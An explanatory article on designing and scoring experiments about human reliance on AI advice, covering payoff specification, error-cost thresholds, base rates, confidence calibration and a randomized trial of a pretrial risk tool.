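# Specifying payoffs and the decision problem in experiments on reliance on AI

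## How reliance experiments work and what a decision problem contains

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person sees an AI system's recommendation but makes the final decision. A doctor might read a scan beside a model's diagnosis, or a loan officer might weigh a predicted risk of default. Researchers use "reliance" to mean a behaviour, doing what the AI recommends. Trust is an attitude, and a person can have one without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that the advice is the best option available.

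These arrangements are meant to help the person and the AI do better together than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance. In many experiments, however, the pair has done worse than the AI alone. Researchers usually attribute this to reliance that is not "appropriate". According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the field typically takes appropriate reliance to mean submitting the AI's recommendation when it is correct and not when it is incorrect. By that definition, people who accept wrong advice overrely on the AI, and people who reject right advice underrely on it. Whether the person is at fault in either case depends on how the experiment works.

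### The standard experiment

In an example from Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, a participant decides whether to book a flight that may leave late. The screen lists the route, the departure time, the carrier and recent delays. An AI model trained on past flights predicts "delay" or "no delay". After perhaps twenty flights the session ends, and the researchers count how often the participant followed the AI.

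In the form that most researchers prefer, the participant answers twice. She looks at the flight's details and chooses whether to book. She then sees the AI's prediction and can keep or change her choice. Psychologists developed this procedure to study advice between people and called it the "judge-advisor system", with the participant as the judge.

A recent experiment, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), follows the procedure closely. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind. Some predicted from a census profile whether a person earned more than $50,000, others predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and others predicted whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. Participants made a prediction and rated their confidence in it, read the predictions of one, three or five AI models with short explanations, and then predicted and rated again. The researchers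 picked models that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%). Participants' first predictions were right 64% of the time on average, so each model was slightly more accurate than the average participant. The researchers paid participants $5.50 for about 50 minutes, with no bonus for correct answers.

Some experiments don't ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants saw used-car listings with advice from the language model GPT-5.1 already on the screen, and judged whether each price was reasonable or too high. They were paid a fixed £2.50. Because participants gave no initial answer, the researchers could not tell whose minds the advice had changed. They measured appropriate reliance as the correctness of the final decision, which ranged from 61.8% to 66.9% depending on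 what else the screen showed. The advice was right on 75% of the listings, by design, so participants would have done better, on average, by always agreeing with it.

Asking participants for their own answer first also has a drawback. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already worked through a case alone may anchor on their own answer and give the AI less weight than they otherwise would. Most researchers accept this possible reduction in reliance because the first answer lets them observe reliance.

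### The usual measures

A hypothetical participant judges twenty flights. As in these studies, her answer is right if she books a flight that leaves on time or passes up one that leaves late. The AI is right on sixteen flights. Her first answer is also right on ten of those and wrong on the other six, and she switches to the AI's answer on three of the six. The AI is wrong on the remaining four flights. Her first answer is also wrong on two of them, and she keeps it both times. Her first answer is right on the other two, and she keeps it on one and switches to the AI's wrong answer on the other.

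Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and counted the measures in each. Their counts are in the last column, next to the made-up participant's results.

| Measure | How researchers compute it | Her result | Studies, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right final answers ÷ all trials | 14/20 = 70% | 16 |
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the AI ÷ all trials | 16/20 = 80% | 8 |
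| Switch rate | changes to the AI's answer ÷ trials where the first answer and the AI disagree | 4/8 = 50% | 8 |
| Overreliance | wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 3/4 = 75% | 13 |
| Underreliance | right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 3/16 = 19% | 8 |
| RAIR (relative AI reliance) | trials with first answer wrong, AI right, final answer right ÷ trials with first answer wrong, AI right | 3/6 = 50% | 10 |
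| RSR (relative self-reliance) | trials with first answer right, AI wrong, final answer right ÷ trials with first answer right, AI wrong | 1/2 = 50% | 9 |

Accuracy, agreement and switching are probably more common in the wider literature than in these counts, because Raees and Papangelis admitted only studies with an objective measure of appropriate reliance and dropped papers that reported nothing beyond those three measures. Their appendix lists seven studies for the switch rate, rather than eight. Of the 22 studies, 20 had participants answer in two or more steps and four used a single step, with some using both.

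Researchers also compute overreliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis describe it in their text as following incorrect advice, which is the definition used in the table. The formula in their appendix instead divides the number of trials on which a correct first answer became a wrong one by the number of all trials with an initial disagreement. For the same behaviour, the participant's overreliance is 75% in the table and one in eight, or 12.5%, by that formula.

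Different measures of reliance can also contradict each other. The participant started at 60% correct and finished at 70%, while the AI alone scored 80%. Those totals suggest that she followed the AI too little, but the overreliance row suggests that she followed it too much, because she accepted three-quarters of its mistakes. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published work, where the team's total score suggests underreliance but the researchers trace most of the lost performance to wrong advice that people accepted.

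The agreement rate has a simpler defect, which is that people who judge cases much as the AI does will often agree with it even if they ignore it. The participant's final answers matched the AI's in sixteen cases, but in twelve of those she had chosen the same answer before seeing its prediction. The switch rate avoids this problem by counting only the cases where the participant and the AI initially disagreed. Guo and colleagues use the same restriction in their formal definition of a reliance level.

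In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues introduced two ratios, RAIR and RSR, to separate the disagreements in which the AI was right from those in which the person was right. Both ratios exclude trials where the person's first answer matches the AI's, because a final answer that also matches doesn't show whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she instead switches to a different answer, it is doubtful whether that should be called reliance. Both ratios run from 0 to 1. A high RAIR means that people usually accept correct advice after a wrong first answer, and a high RSR means that they usually keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong.

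RAIR and RSR together can show differences in behaviour that the agreement rate does not. In *More Isn't Always Better*, participants with a single AI agreed with it at similar rates on the income cases (86%) and the recidivism cases (80%). But RAIR was 59% for income and 36% for recidivism, while RSR was 49% and 73%. Participants stuck to their first answers far more often on the recidivism cases, whether or not they should have.

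When a question has more than two possible answers, a participant and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Such trials count toward the switch rate but not toward RAIR or RSR. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 participants logic questions with four options each, so they also reported accuracy on all the trials with an initial disagreement. Five of the 22 studies in the review use that measure.

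A perfect score on each ratio would be 1. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach it, because some of an AI's errors are random and nothing on the screen reveals them. Their expectation is sensible, but if even a flawless participant can't score 1, we can't tell from the ratio alone whether a RAIR of 0.5 is poor or the best anyone could do.

### The parts of a decision problem

All of these measures grade an answer against what turned out to be true. Hullman and colleagues object to this, arguing that researchers should judge a choice by the score it could be expected to earn, given what the person knew at the time. For example, if someone reads a forecast and takes an umbrella but it stays dry, taking the umbrella was not a mistake if rain was likely enough and getting wet was bad enough.

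To do so, a researcher needs a full description of the task, or decision problem. Hullman and colleagues draw their definition from two older fields. They use statistical decision theory, along with expected utility theory, to explain what makes a choice good when the facts are uncertain, and information economics to explain how a piece of information bears on a decision.

The **state**, θ, is the fact unknown to the participant when she decides. In the flight experiment, θ is 1 if the flight will leave late and 0 if it won't. The **signal**, v, is everything the trial shows her, here the flight's details and the AI's output. The **data-generating model**, π, is the joint distribution of signals and states from which trials are drawn, so π(v, θ) is the probability that a trial has signal v and state θ. Summing π over all signals gives the **prior**, p(θ), the probability of each state before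 she has seen anything. For a yes-or-no state like this one, the prior is the base rate, the share of flights that leave late.

The **action**, a, is what she chooses, here to book or not to book. Actions and states are easy to confuse because in many experiments the participant simply predicts the state. In the flight experiment, however, the AI predicts whether there will be a delay, and the participant decides whether to buy a ticket. "Following the AI" therefore has to mean not booking after "delay" and booking after "no delay", which makes sense only if the payoffs make those the better choices after each prediction.

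The payoffs are the job of the **scoring rule**, S(a, θ), which assigns a score to every combination of action and state. Hullman and colleagues suggest this one, in dollars:

| | Flight on time | Flight late |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Don't book | −0.50 | +0.80 |

With these parts in hand, one can work out the best choice on any trial. The participant starts from the prior, sees the signal, and updates by Bayes' rule to the posterior, q(θ), the probability of each state given that signal:

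q(θ) = π(v, θ) ÷ Σ π(v, θ′), where the sum runs over all states θ′.

The **normative decision** is the action with the highest expected score under the posterior:

a* = argmax over a of Σ q(θ) · S(a, θ), where the sum runs over all states θ.

For example, suppose that 20 of every 100 flights leave late, and that the AI correctly predicts 80% of the late flights and 80% of the on-time ones. For simplicity, the signal here is the AI's prediction alone, without the flight's details. The AI predicts "delay" for 16 of the 20 late flights and for 16 of the 80 on-time ones. The posterior probability of a delay given a "delay" prediction is therefore 16 out of 32, or 50%, even though the AI is right 80% of the time overall.

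When the participant sees "delay", she should not book, because her expected score is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × (−1.00) = −0.25 if she books and 0.5 × (−0.50) + 0.5 × 0.80 = +0.15 if she doesn't. After "no delay", only 4 flights in 68 (about 6%) leave late, so she should book, which gives an expected score of about +0.41 compared with −0.42 for not booking. With these numbers, the normative decision is to follow the AI every time.

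Suppose a participant does exactly that. On half of the "delay" trials, the flight leaves on time. The usual definition counts each of those trials as overreliance because she accepted wrong advice. She accepts every piece of wrong advice she gets, so her overreliance rate is 100%, yet nobody with the same information could have expected to earn more.

Hullman and colleagues say they don't expect participants to behave like ideal Bayesian agents. The ideal agent is a benchmark for measuring how far a participant's decision falls short of the best one available. But the benchmark can be defined only if the experiment specifies every part of the decision problem, and the shortfall is the participant's mistake only if she had enough information to find the best decision herself.

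Schemmer and colleagues introduced their two ratios, RAIR and RSR, in an experiment in which about 200 participants sorted 16 hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Participants received a base payment plus 12 cents for each correct decision. The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on exactly half, and they gave participants no figure for its performance. In the group that saw the AI's advice without explanations, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR was 71.87%. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the low RAIR as "a severe share of under-reliance on AI".

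A participant who assumed the AI was 86% accurate, and who found the reviews as hard as most people do, had good reason to switch at nearly every disagreement, though she would have ended up with about 50% correct. A participant who knew that the AI was right only half the time had little reason to switch unless something in a particular review changed her mind. The group's first answers were right 55.5% of the time and its final answers 53.94%. This difference is too small to mean much, but it gives no sign that people lost out by ignoring the advice. A reliance rate of 29.59% therefore looks far too low for the first participant and quite possibly too high for the second. Because the instructions allowed either assumption, a study must specify more than these instructions did before "too much" or "too little" reliance has a meaning.

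## How error costs decide when following the AI is right

The two imagined participants in the hotel-review experiment differed in what they believed about the AI, but people who agree on every probability can also be right to choose differently, because the same mistake is worse for one of them. Suppose two travellers accept an AI's estimate that a flight has a 40% chance of leaving late. One is going on holiday and the other has to reach a wedding that evening. The holidaymaker can sensibly book a flight that the wedding guest should avoid, and neither has misjudged the AI.

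### The threshold

A yes-or-no decision can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm (false positive) means acting as if an event will happen when it doesn't, and a miss (false negative) means failing to act when it does. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard derivation. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm, c_FN the cost of a miss, and p the posterior probability of the event.

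Acting costs something only if the event fails to happen, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Holding back costs something only if the event does happen, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is one half, and the best choice is to act as if the more likely outcome will happen. In an example from Yamin and colleagues, a college decides whether to give a struggling student extra support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. A student with a 20% chance of dropping out should therefore get the support, even though she will probably stay without it.

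Experiments usually state payoffs rather than costs. In each state, the cost of an error is the payoff from the better action minus the payoff from the action the participant chose. For the flight payoffs that Hullman and colleagues suggest, the event is a delay, and acting on it means not booking.

| State | Right action | Wrong action | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight on time | Book: +0.50 | Don't book: −0.50 | 1.00 (false alarm) |
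| Flight late | Don't book: +0.80 | Book: −1.00 | 1.80 (miss) |

The participant should book if the chance of delay is below 1.00 ÷ 2.80, or about 0.36. This threshold includes what she would have earned by choosing correctly. Using only the two negative payoffs would give 0.50 ÷ 1.50, or 0.33, which is too low. At a 35% chance of delay, booking is worth −0.025 and not booking −0.045, so she should still book.

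Because only the differences matter, some changes to a payment scheme don't affect which choice is right. A researcher could add a dollar to both payoffs for late flights, or double every payoff in the table, and the threshold would stay at 0.36. Doubling might still make people try harder.

### One booking under two rules

Suppose the AI gives a flight a 40% chance of delay, and this is the correct posterior given everything on the screen. The AI predicts "no delay" because on-time departure is more likely. A participant follows the prediction and books the flight.

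Under the payoffs above, the expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × (−1.00) = −0.10 for booking and 0.6 × (−0.50) + 0.4 × 0.80 = +0.02 for not booking. She should have turned the flight down, and following the AI lowered her expected payoff by 12 cents.

Hullman and colleagues also describe a simpler scheme, in which participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents for each late flight they book and each on-time flight they don't book. Under this scheme, booking has an expected loss of 20 cents and not booking has an expected loss of 30 cents, so her decision to book with the same information is appropriate reliance, although it was overreliance under the first scheme.

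Part of the problem is that the AI predicts "delay" only above 50%, a cut-off that suits equal error costs. Under the unequal payoffs, its "no delay" is bad advice for every flight between 36% and 50%. A developer who knew the payoffs could move the cut-off to 36% so that the label matched the best choice. Showing the percentage would also help if participants could work out the threshold themselves.

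If the screen shows only the AI's label, error costs can determine whether the AI is worth consulting. In the earlier example with an 80% accurate AI, half the flights labelled "delay" left late, as did 1 in 17 (about 6%) of those labelled "no delay". Comparing each rate with the threshold gives the best choice at any ratio of error costs.

| A false alarm costs | After "delay" | After "no delay" | Best use of the AI |
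|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/16 as much as a miss | Don't book | Don't book | Disregard "no delay" |
| Between 1/16 as much and the same | Don't book | Book | Always follow |
| More than a miss | Book | Book | Disregard "delay" |

A traveller whose only alternative is a very expensive ticket might belong in the bottom row. She should book every time and never follow a "delay" prediction, even though the AI is right on 80% of flights.

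### What counting right answers assumes

Scoring decisions by accuracy sets error costs, though researchers may not realize it. A right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, so both errors have the same cost of one point, which puts the threshold at 50%.

The usual reliance measures also make this assumption, though less visibly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, counts overreliance whenever a person abandons a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. For flights, this includes two mistakes with different costs. A participant who was going to book an on-time flight might turn it down because the AI wrongly predicts a delay, which costs her $1.00. A participant who was going to turn down a late flight might book it because the AI wrongly predicts no delay, which costs her $1.80. Ten mistakes of the first kind cost $10 and ten of the second cost $18, but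 the overreliance count is ten in both cases.

Counting every error alike is sometimes sensible. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, treats 0% as the optimal rate for both overreliance and underreliance. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take correct advice, and wrong advice misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started out right. The researchers concluded that designers should target underreliance. Treating all errors as equally bad seems fair here, because a wrong answer to a factual question is neither a false alarm nor a miss. The same conclusion would be much harder to defend from these percentages in cancer screening, where a false alarm and a miss can do different amounts of harm.

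In medicine, scoring both kinds of error equally can make a consistent doctor look erratic. Suppose a doctor considers a missed disease nine times as bad as a false diagnosis, so she should diagnose disease whenever its probability exceeds 10%. She and the AI disagree about two groups of patients, and in both the probability of disease given all the evidence is 30%. In the first group, she leaned towards "healthy" and the AI predicts "disease", so she should switch. The AI will be wrong for 70% of these patients, and the usual measures will count her switches as overreliance. In the second group, she leaned towards "disease" and the AI predicts "healthy", so she should keep her own answer. The AI will be right for 70% of these patients, so she will appear to underrely on it, even though she applied the same threshold to both groups.

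*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) presents a case study where missing a disease costs more than a false diagnosis. The expert is more willing to accept advice that contradicts their own diagnosis when the AI suggests disease than when it suggests the patient is healthy. One AI adviser, designed to reduce decision losses, almost exclusively advised the expert to change negative diagnoses to positive ones. Unequal costs thus affect both which advice the AI should give and which advice the expert should take.

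### Paying by one rule and analyzing by another

Even with sensible, clearly explained payoffs, a researcher can misread what participants' choices imply about their beliefs by analyzing those choices under a different scoring rule. Hullman and colleagues explain that a scoring rule gives an action its "meaning" by fixing the range of beliefs for which that action is best. Under the flight payoffs, a participant who understands the task books when she thinks a delay is less than 36% likely. A researcher who analyzes her choices under accuracy scoring would take a booking to mean only that she thinks a delay is less than 50% likely.

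In a hypothetical experiment, participants decide whether to book each of 100 flights. Each flight has a 40% chance of delay, and exactly 40 leave late. The AI predicts "no delay" for all of them, and the researchers pay participants by the unequal payoffs. Anna turns down every flight and earns $2. Ben follows the AI, books every flight and loses $10. When the researchers analyze accuracy, Ben scores 60% and Anna scores 40%. Anna has also rejected all 60 pieces of correct advice, so her underreliance rate is 100%. The analysis therefore rates Anna as the worse decision-maker, even though she responded correctly to the payoffs.

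The reverse mismatch is just as unfair. If researchers pay a fixed amount for each right answer and later decide that booking late flights was the serious error, they will fault participants for not taking more care to avoid an error that nobody told them was worse.

Under a flat fee, every action earns the same amount, so both error costs are zero and the formula for the threshold becomes 0 ÷ 0. The experiments with used-car listings and with several AI models, both described earlier, paid participants this way. Most participants in such studies probably try to be right anyway, but that doesn't settle how they should trade one error against the other. Hullman and colleagues recommend giving participants a scoring rule even when their pay doesn't depend on it, which at least lets everyone know what counts as doing well.

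Yamin and colleagues tested how language models respond when a cost is missing. In one version of the student example, they replaced the cost of unnecessary support with a sentence saying that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. That sentence seems relevant but doesn't give a cost, so there is no threshold for the decision. The correct response is to report a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. Human participants in reliance experiments rarely have that option. They usually have to choose "book" or "don't book", and if they haven't been told the costs, they have to assume them.

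Payoffs can also be fully specified and still be useless for the research question. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study of election forecasts in which participants choose each time whether to vote, and earn 25 cents whenever their candidate wins a simulated election. Voting is free and doesn't affect the simulated result, so voting and not voting are equally good choices. The imagined researchers nevertheless conclude that the display whose viewers respond most to close races produces the best decisions. Charging 25 cents to vote would create a correct answer, but it would be never to vote, whatever the forecast shows, so the experiment still couldn't reveal which display is best.

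Hullman and colleagues found mismatched rules in most of the published studies they examined. They hold that the two rules should match, but they allow researchers who collect probabilities under a proper scoring rule to apply other costs to them afterwards.

### A trial that left the costs open

Researchers can work out which error costs each conclusion holds for, instead of choosing one pair of costs. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judicial officer decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit.

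The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a released person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues use "AI" broadly to include such formulas. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and that the officer saw the recommendation in a randomly selected half of hearings. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled, and present their results as an illustration of the method.

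The state here is whether the person would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond. A miss is a release followed by a crime, and a false alarm is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Ben-Michael and colleagues set the cost of a miss to 1 and call the relative cost of a false alarm ℓ₀₁, here shortened to ℓ. They judge any way of making the decisions by its expected loss:

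loss = share of cases that are misses + ℓ × share of cases that are false alarms.

In these terms, the threshold for imposing bail is ℓ ÷ (1 + ℓ). The value of ℓ can also determine whether a recommendation helps or harms. A recommendation that cut misses by 2 percentage points but added 3 points of false alarms would help if ℓ were below two-thirds and harm if ℓ were above it.

In all such studies, nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment avoids this problem when comparing a judge's decisions with and without the tool. Both groups of cases should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so if a judge who sees the tool correctly releases fewer of them, that judge must be imposing unnecessary cash bail on correspondingly more.

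The judge disagreed with the tool's recommendation in about 30% of cases when deciding without it and in about 25% when able to see it. The shares of misses and false alarms did not change significantly, nor did the total error rate. The data therefore do not show whether the judge does better alone or with the tool when the two errors have equal costs. Because neither kind of error changed detectably, the data also give little reason to prefer either option at other values of ℓ.

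Evaluating the tool alone is harder because it never decided a case. Where the judge and the tool agree, they make the same errors, and where the judge released someone the tool would have held, the outcome is on record. But where the judge imposed bail and the tool recommended release, no one knows how the defendant would have behaved if released. These cases made up 9.4% of the hearings in which the judge was not shown the tool's recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had, and tested values of ℓ from 0.01 to 100.

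For new crimes, the results favor the judge alone over the tool alone when ℓ is at least 1.78. Below that, the data don't settle which is better, so the tool alone is not preferred anywhere in the range. A longer preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), gives cut-offs for the other two outcomes.

| Outcome | Share of cases | Judge alone preferred when ℓ is at least | Threshold for bail at that ℓ |
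|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 18% | 1.63 | 62% |
| New crime | 25% | 1.78 | 64% |
| New violent crime | 5% | 0.35 | 26% |

The last column applies the threshold formula to each cut-off. The cut-off for violent crime is probably low because violent crime is rare. The tool recommends bail more often than the judge imposes it, and if only about one person in twenty goes on to commit a violent crime, most of the extra bail is unnecessary by that measure.

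Ben-Michael and colleagues summarize these results as showing that replacing the judge with the tool worsens classification performance. For new crimes, that conclusion depends on the error costs. The overall ranking is undetermined at equal costs, where ℓ is 1 and so below 1.78, and also if a new crime is considered ten times as bad as unnecessary bail. For white arrestees and for women, the ranking is undetermined from the new-crime data at every value of ℓ tested. Comparing the tool alone with the judge who could see its recommendation gives broadly similar results, although they are ambiguous for white arrestees and for men.

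The researchers also asked an older language model, Llama 3, to decide the same cases, and it too imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. Their prompt told it to release people if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was "too high", and to require bail if the risks of misconduct were "too high". The prompt did not specify the costs of the errors, so the model had no stated threshold to apply. The additional unnecessary bail may reflect an unstated trade-off between the errors as much as poor prediction.

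The main analysis also assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, including bail for someone who would otherwise have offended. This is reasonable only if bail prevents the offence. Griffin and colleagues estimate that the bail decision changes whether a person misbehaves for only about 5% of those arrested. That would help explain why the full trial found new crimes in 28% of cases with the tool and 27% without it.

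Suppose a new crime counts as a loss of 1 and unnecessary bail as a loss of 0.2. If bail prevents every crime and burdens only people who would have behaved well, it is worth imposing when the probability p that the person would otherwise offend exceeds 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17%. Now suppose instead that bail prevents one crime in five and burdens everyone equally. Imposing it then avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × p but always causes a loss of 0.2, so it is not worth imposing on anyone who is less than certain to offend.

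Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both options, and their appendix allows correct decisions to have costs too. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) study losses that depend on what would have happened under decisions not taken. They show that with two options, any additive loss of this kind ranks policies exactly as some standard loss does. With three or more options, such as several levels of bail, it may rank policies in ways that no standard loss can.

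### Whose costs count

Unnecessary bail harms the arrested person, and a wrong release harms a future victim. The court cares about missed hearings, and the county pays for the jail. No statistical method can determine what ratio of error costs these people should agree on. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) argues that statisticians shouldn't try to prescribe one, because the choice expresses a decision-maker's preferences, ethical judgments or legal duties.

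Someone may have decided how much risk justifies a recommendation before the human sees any advice. Griffin and colleagues explain that in Dane County, the formula behind the recommendation combined the risk scores with local policies and values, state law and available resources. A judge who rejects a recommendation of cash bail may therefore accept the tool's estimate of the risk but disagree about how much risk justifies bail. Calling her decision underreliance would then treat a disagreement about values as a failure to use information.

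Laboratory participants bring their own values too. A participant predicting whether a defendant will reoffend might hate to wrongly label someone a criminal. If she considers that error nine times as bad as failing to identify someone who will reoffend, she should predict reoffending only when she thinks its probability is above 90%. An accuracy score will then count many of her choices as errors, although the researchers never told her to weigh the two mistakes equally.

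Letting participants apply their own values may not make their behaviour in an experiment more realistic. Hullman and colleagues argue that variation in a vaguely described experiment is poor evidence about real-world values, because participants may simply be guessing what the researchers want. They are replying to a related criticism, that setting a single clear target can suppress variety in harmful ways. Researchers also can't expect a traveller's real motives to carry over to an imaginary flight. Those who want to learn what people value can study that directly, without grading people's decisions, and can use the results to set the scoring rule in a later experiment and explain that rule to new participants.

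A hospital could reasonably run such an experiment with its own costs, and a patients' group could use different ones. Each would have to say whose costs it used, since a doctor who relies on the AI appropriately by the hospital's standard may rely on it too much by the patients'. Where the parties can't agree, a researcher can follow Ben-Michael and colleagues and report the range of costs over which a conclusion holds. For the flight with a 40% chance of delay, following the AI's "no delay" and booking is right for anyone who loses more than two-thirds as much by passing up an on-time flight as by booking a late one, and a mistake for anyone who loses less than that.

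## What participants must know about base rates and the AI's accuracy

The traveller in the last example knew that her flight had a 40% chance of leaving late. Participants in reliance experiments often have to work out such a probability themselves, from a prediction and perhaps a sentence in the instructions about how accurate the AI is. If the instructions leave out information needed for the calculation, even a perfect reasoner can't tell whether to follow the AI.

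### Why an accuracy figure is not enough

Take the AI from the earlier flight example, which correctly predicts 80% of late flights and 80% of on-time ones, and let b be the base rate of delays. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a delay after the AI predicts "delay" is

P(late | "delay") = 0.8 × b ÷ (0.8 × b + 0.2 × (1 − b)).

The numerator is the share of all flights that leave late and get a "delay" prediction. The denominator adds the share that leave on time but also get a "delay" prediction. If half of flights leave late, a "delay" prediction is right 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 80%, of the time. If one in ten leaves late, it is right 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 31%, of the time. The AI is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second it has far more on-time flights to get wrong.

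| Late flights per 100 | "Delay" predictions per 100 | Late flights among those | Chance of delay after "delay" | Chance of delay after "no delay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 20% |
| 20 | 32 | 16 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 26 | 8 | 31% | 3% |

If both kinds of error are penalized equally, the threshold is a 50% chance of delay. A participant who sees the AI predict "delay" should therefore turn the flight down if half of flights leave late, but book it if only one in ten does. In the second case she should book every flight, because that is right 90% of the time, while following the AI is right 80% of the time. The two policies are equally accurate when 20% of flights leave late.

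Suppose the researchers tell participants that the AI is 80% accurate but not how often flights are delayed. One participant assumes that about half the flights will be late, since the experiment is about delays. Another remembers that most of her own flights left on time. They respond to the same "delay" prediction in opposite ways, and each chooses correctly given what she assumed. Hullman and colleagues describe an imagined flight study with this flaw, in which the researchers still conclude that explanations of the AI's predictions make people overrely on it.

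An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show how the errors divide between late and on-time flights. Suppose half of flights leave late and two AIs are each 80% accurate. One gets every on-time flight right and 60% of the late ones, so its "delay" predictions are always correct. The other gets every late flight right and 60% of the on-time ones, so its "delay" predictions are correct only 71% of the time. Participants who see only the label need the base rate and the AI's accuracy on each kind of flight, or equivalent information.

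People who have all these numbers often misuse them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, introduced earlier for its measure of overreliance, gives the standard medical example. A mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and is negative for 90% of women without cancer, but only 1% of the women screened have cancer, so about 7% of those who test positive have it. Physicians sometimes put that figure at 80%, an error called base-rate neglect. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, traces research on the error to experiments of the 1970s and 1980s and notes that later work disputes how universal it is. Researchers can test for base-rate neglect only in participants who know the base rate.

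### What "confidence" means

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each prediction, which seems to solve the problem because it concerns this flight rather than flights in general. Whether it does depends on what the score measures. In the imagined study of Hullman and colleagues, the screen shows "the model's confidence in its prediction", and that phrase could refer to either of two probabilities:

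- P(correct | features), the chance that the AI is right about a flight with these details
- P(correct | features, prediction), the chance that it is right about a flight with these details when it makes this prediction

Participants don't need to know the base rate if they know how often predictions like the one they see are right for similar flights. If the AI predicts "delay" and such predictions are right 70% of the time, the chance of a delay is 70%. If it predicts "no delay" and such predictions are also right 70% of the time, the chance of a delay is 30%. Either number is the posterior probability of a delay, which the participant can compare directly with her threshold.

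The first probability averages over predictions that the AI did not make. This makes no difference if the AI uses only the details on the screen, because those details then fix its prediction. But suppose the AI also uses a weather feed that participants can't see. Among 100 evening flights that look identical on the screen, it predicts "no delay" for 80 and is right on 76 of them, and it predicts "delay" for 20 and is right on 8. It is right on 84 of the 100, so by the first definition its confidence is 84% for each flight. A participant who reads "delay, 84% confidence" will turn the flight down, but the chance of a delay is 8 in 20, or 40%, so she should book if the two errors are equally bad.

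Hullman and colleagues recommend that researchers show participants the second probability and tell them which one it is. Participants who can't tell which probability they have don't benefit from having the right one.

Developers often check that confidence scores are "calibrated", meaning that predictions with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. Gupta and Ramdas show in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) that scores can pass this test perfectly and still contain large errors. In their example, a model gives 60% confidence to two equally common diagnoses, one of which is right 20% of the time and the other 100%. The average is 60%, so the model passes, but the score is badly wrong for every patient. They found a milder version of this problem in a real image classifier, whose predictions with confidence between 50% and 60% were about as accurate as claimed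 overall, but were right about 20% of the time for one predicted category and about 90% for another. They recommend checking calibration separately for each predicted label, since users always see the label along with the score.

Some experiments show participants confidence scores that aren't calibrated. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, had 1,224 people predict the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help, and described each score as the chance of being correct that "the model believes". In some groups every score was between 80% and 100%, although the model was right on only 11 of the first 20 dates. Among groups that saw this level of accuracy, participants shown high scores rated the predictions about 7 percentage points more likely to be correct than participants shown low scores did. There was little reliable evidence that they also followed the predictions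 more often. Their caution was appropriate given the model's accuracy in those trials, but they couldn't have known that from what was on the screen.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

To put numbers on the umbrella example from Hullman and colleagues, suppose a forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 unit, and getting soaked is a loss of 4, so taking the umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. Over ten such days, seven of them dry, the expected loss is 7 units with the umbrella and 12 without it. Someone who leaves it at home will usually stay dry and seem to have chosen well, but the decision is still worse every time.

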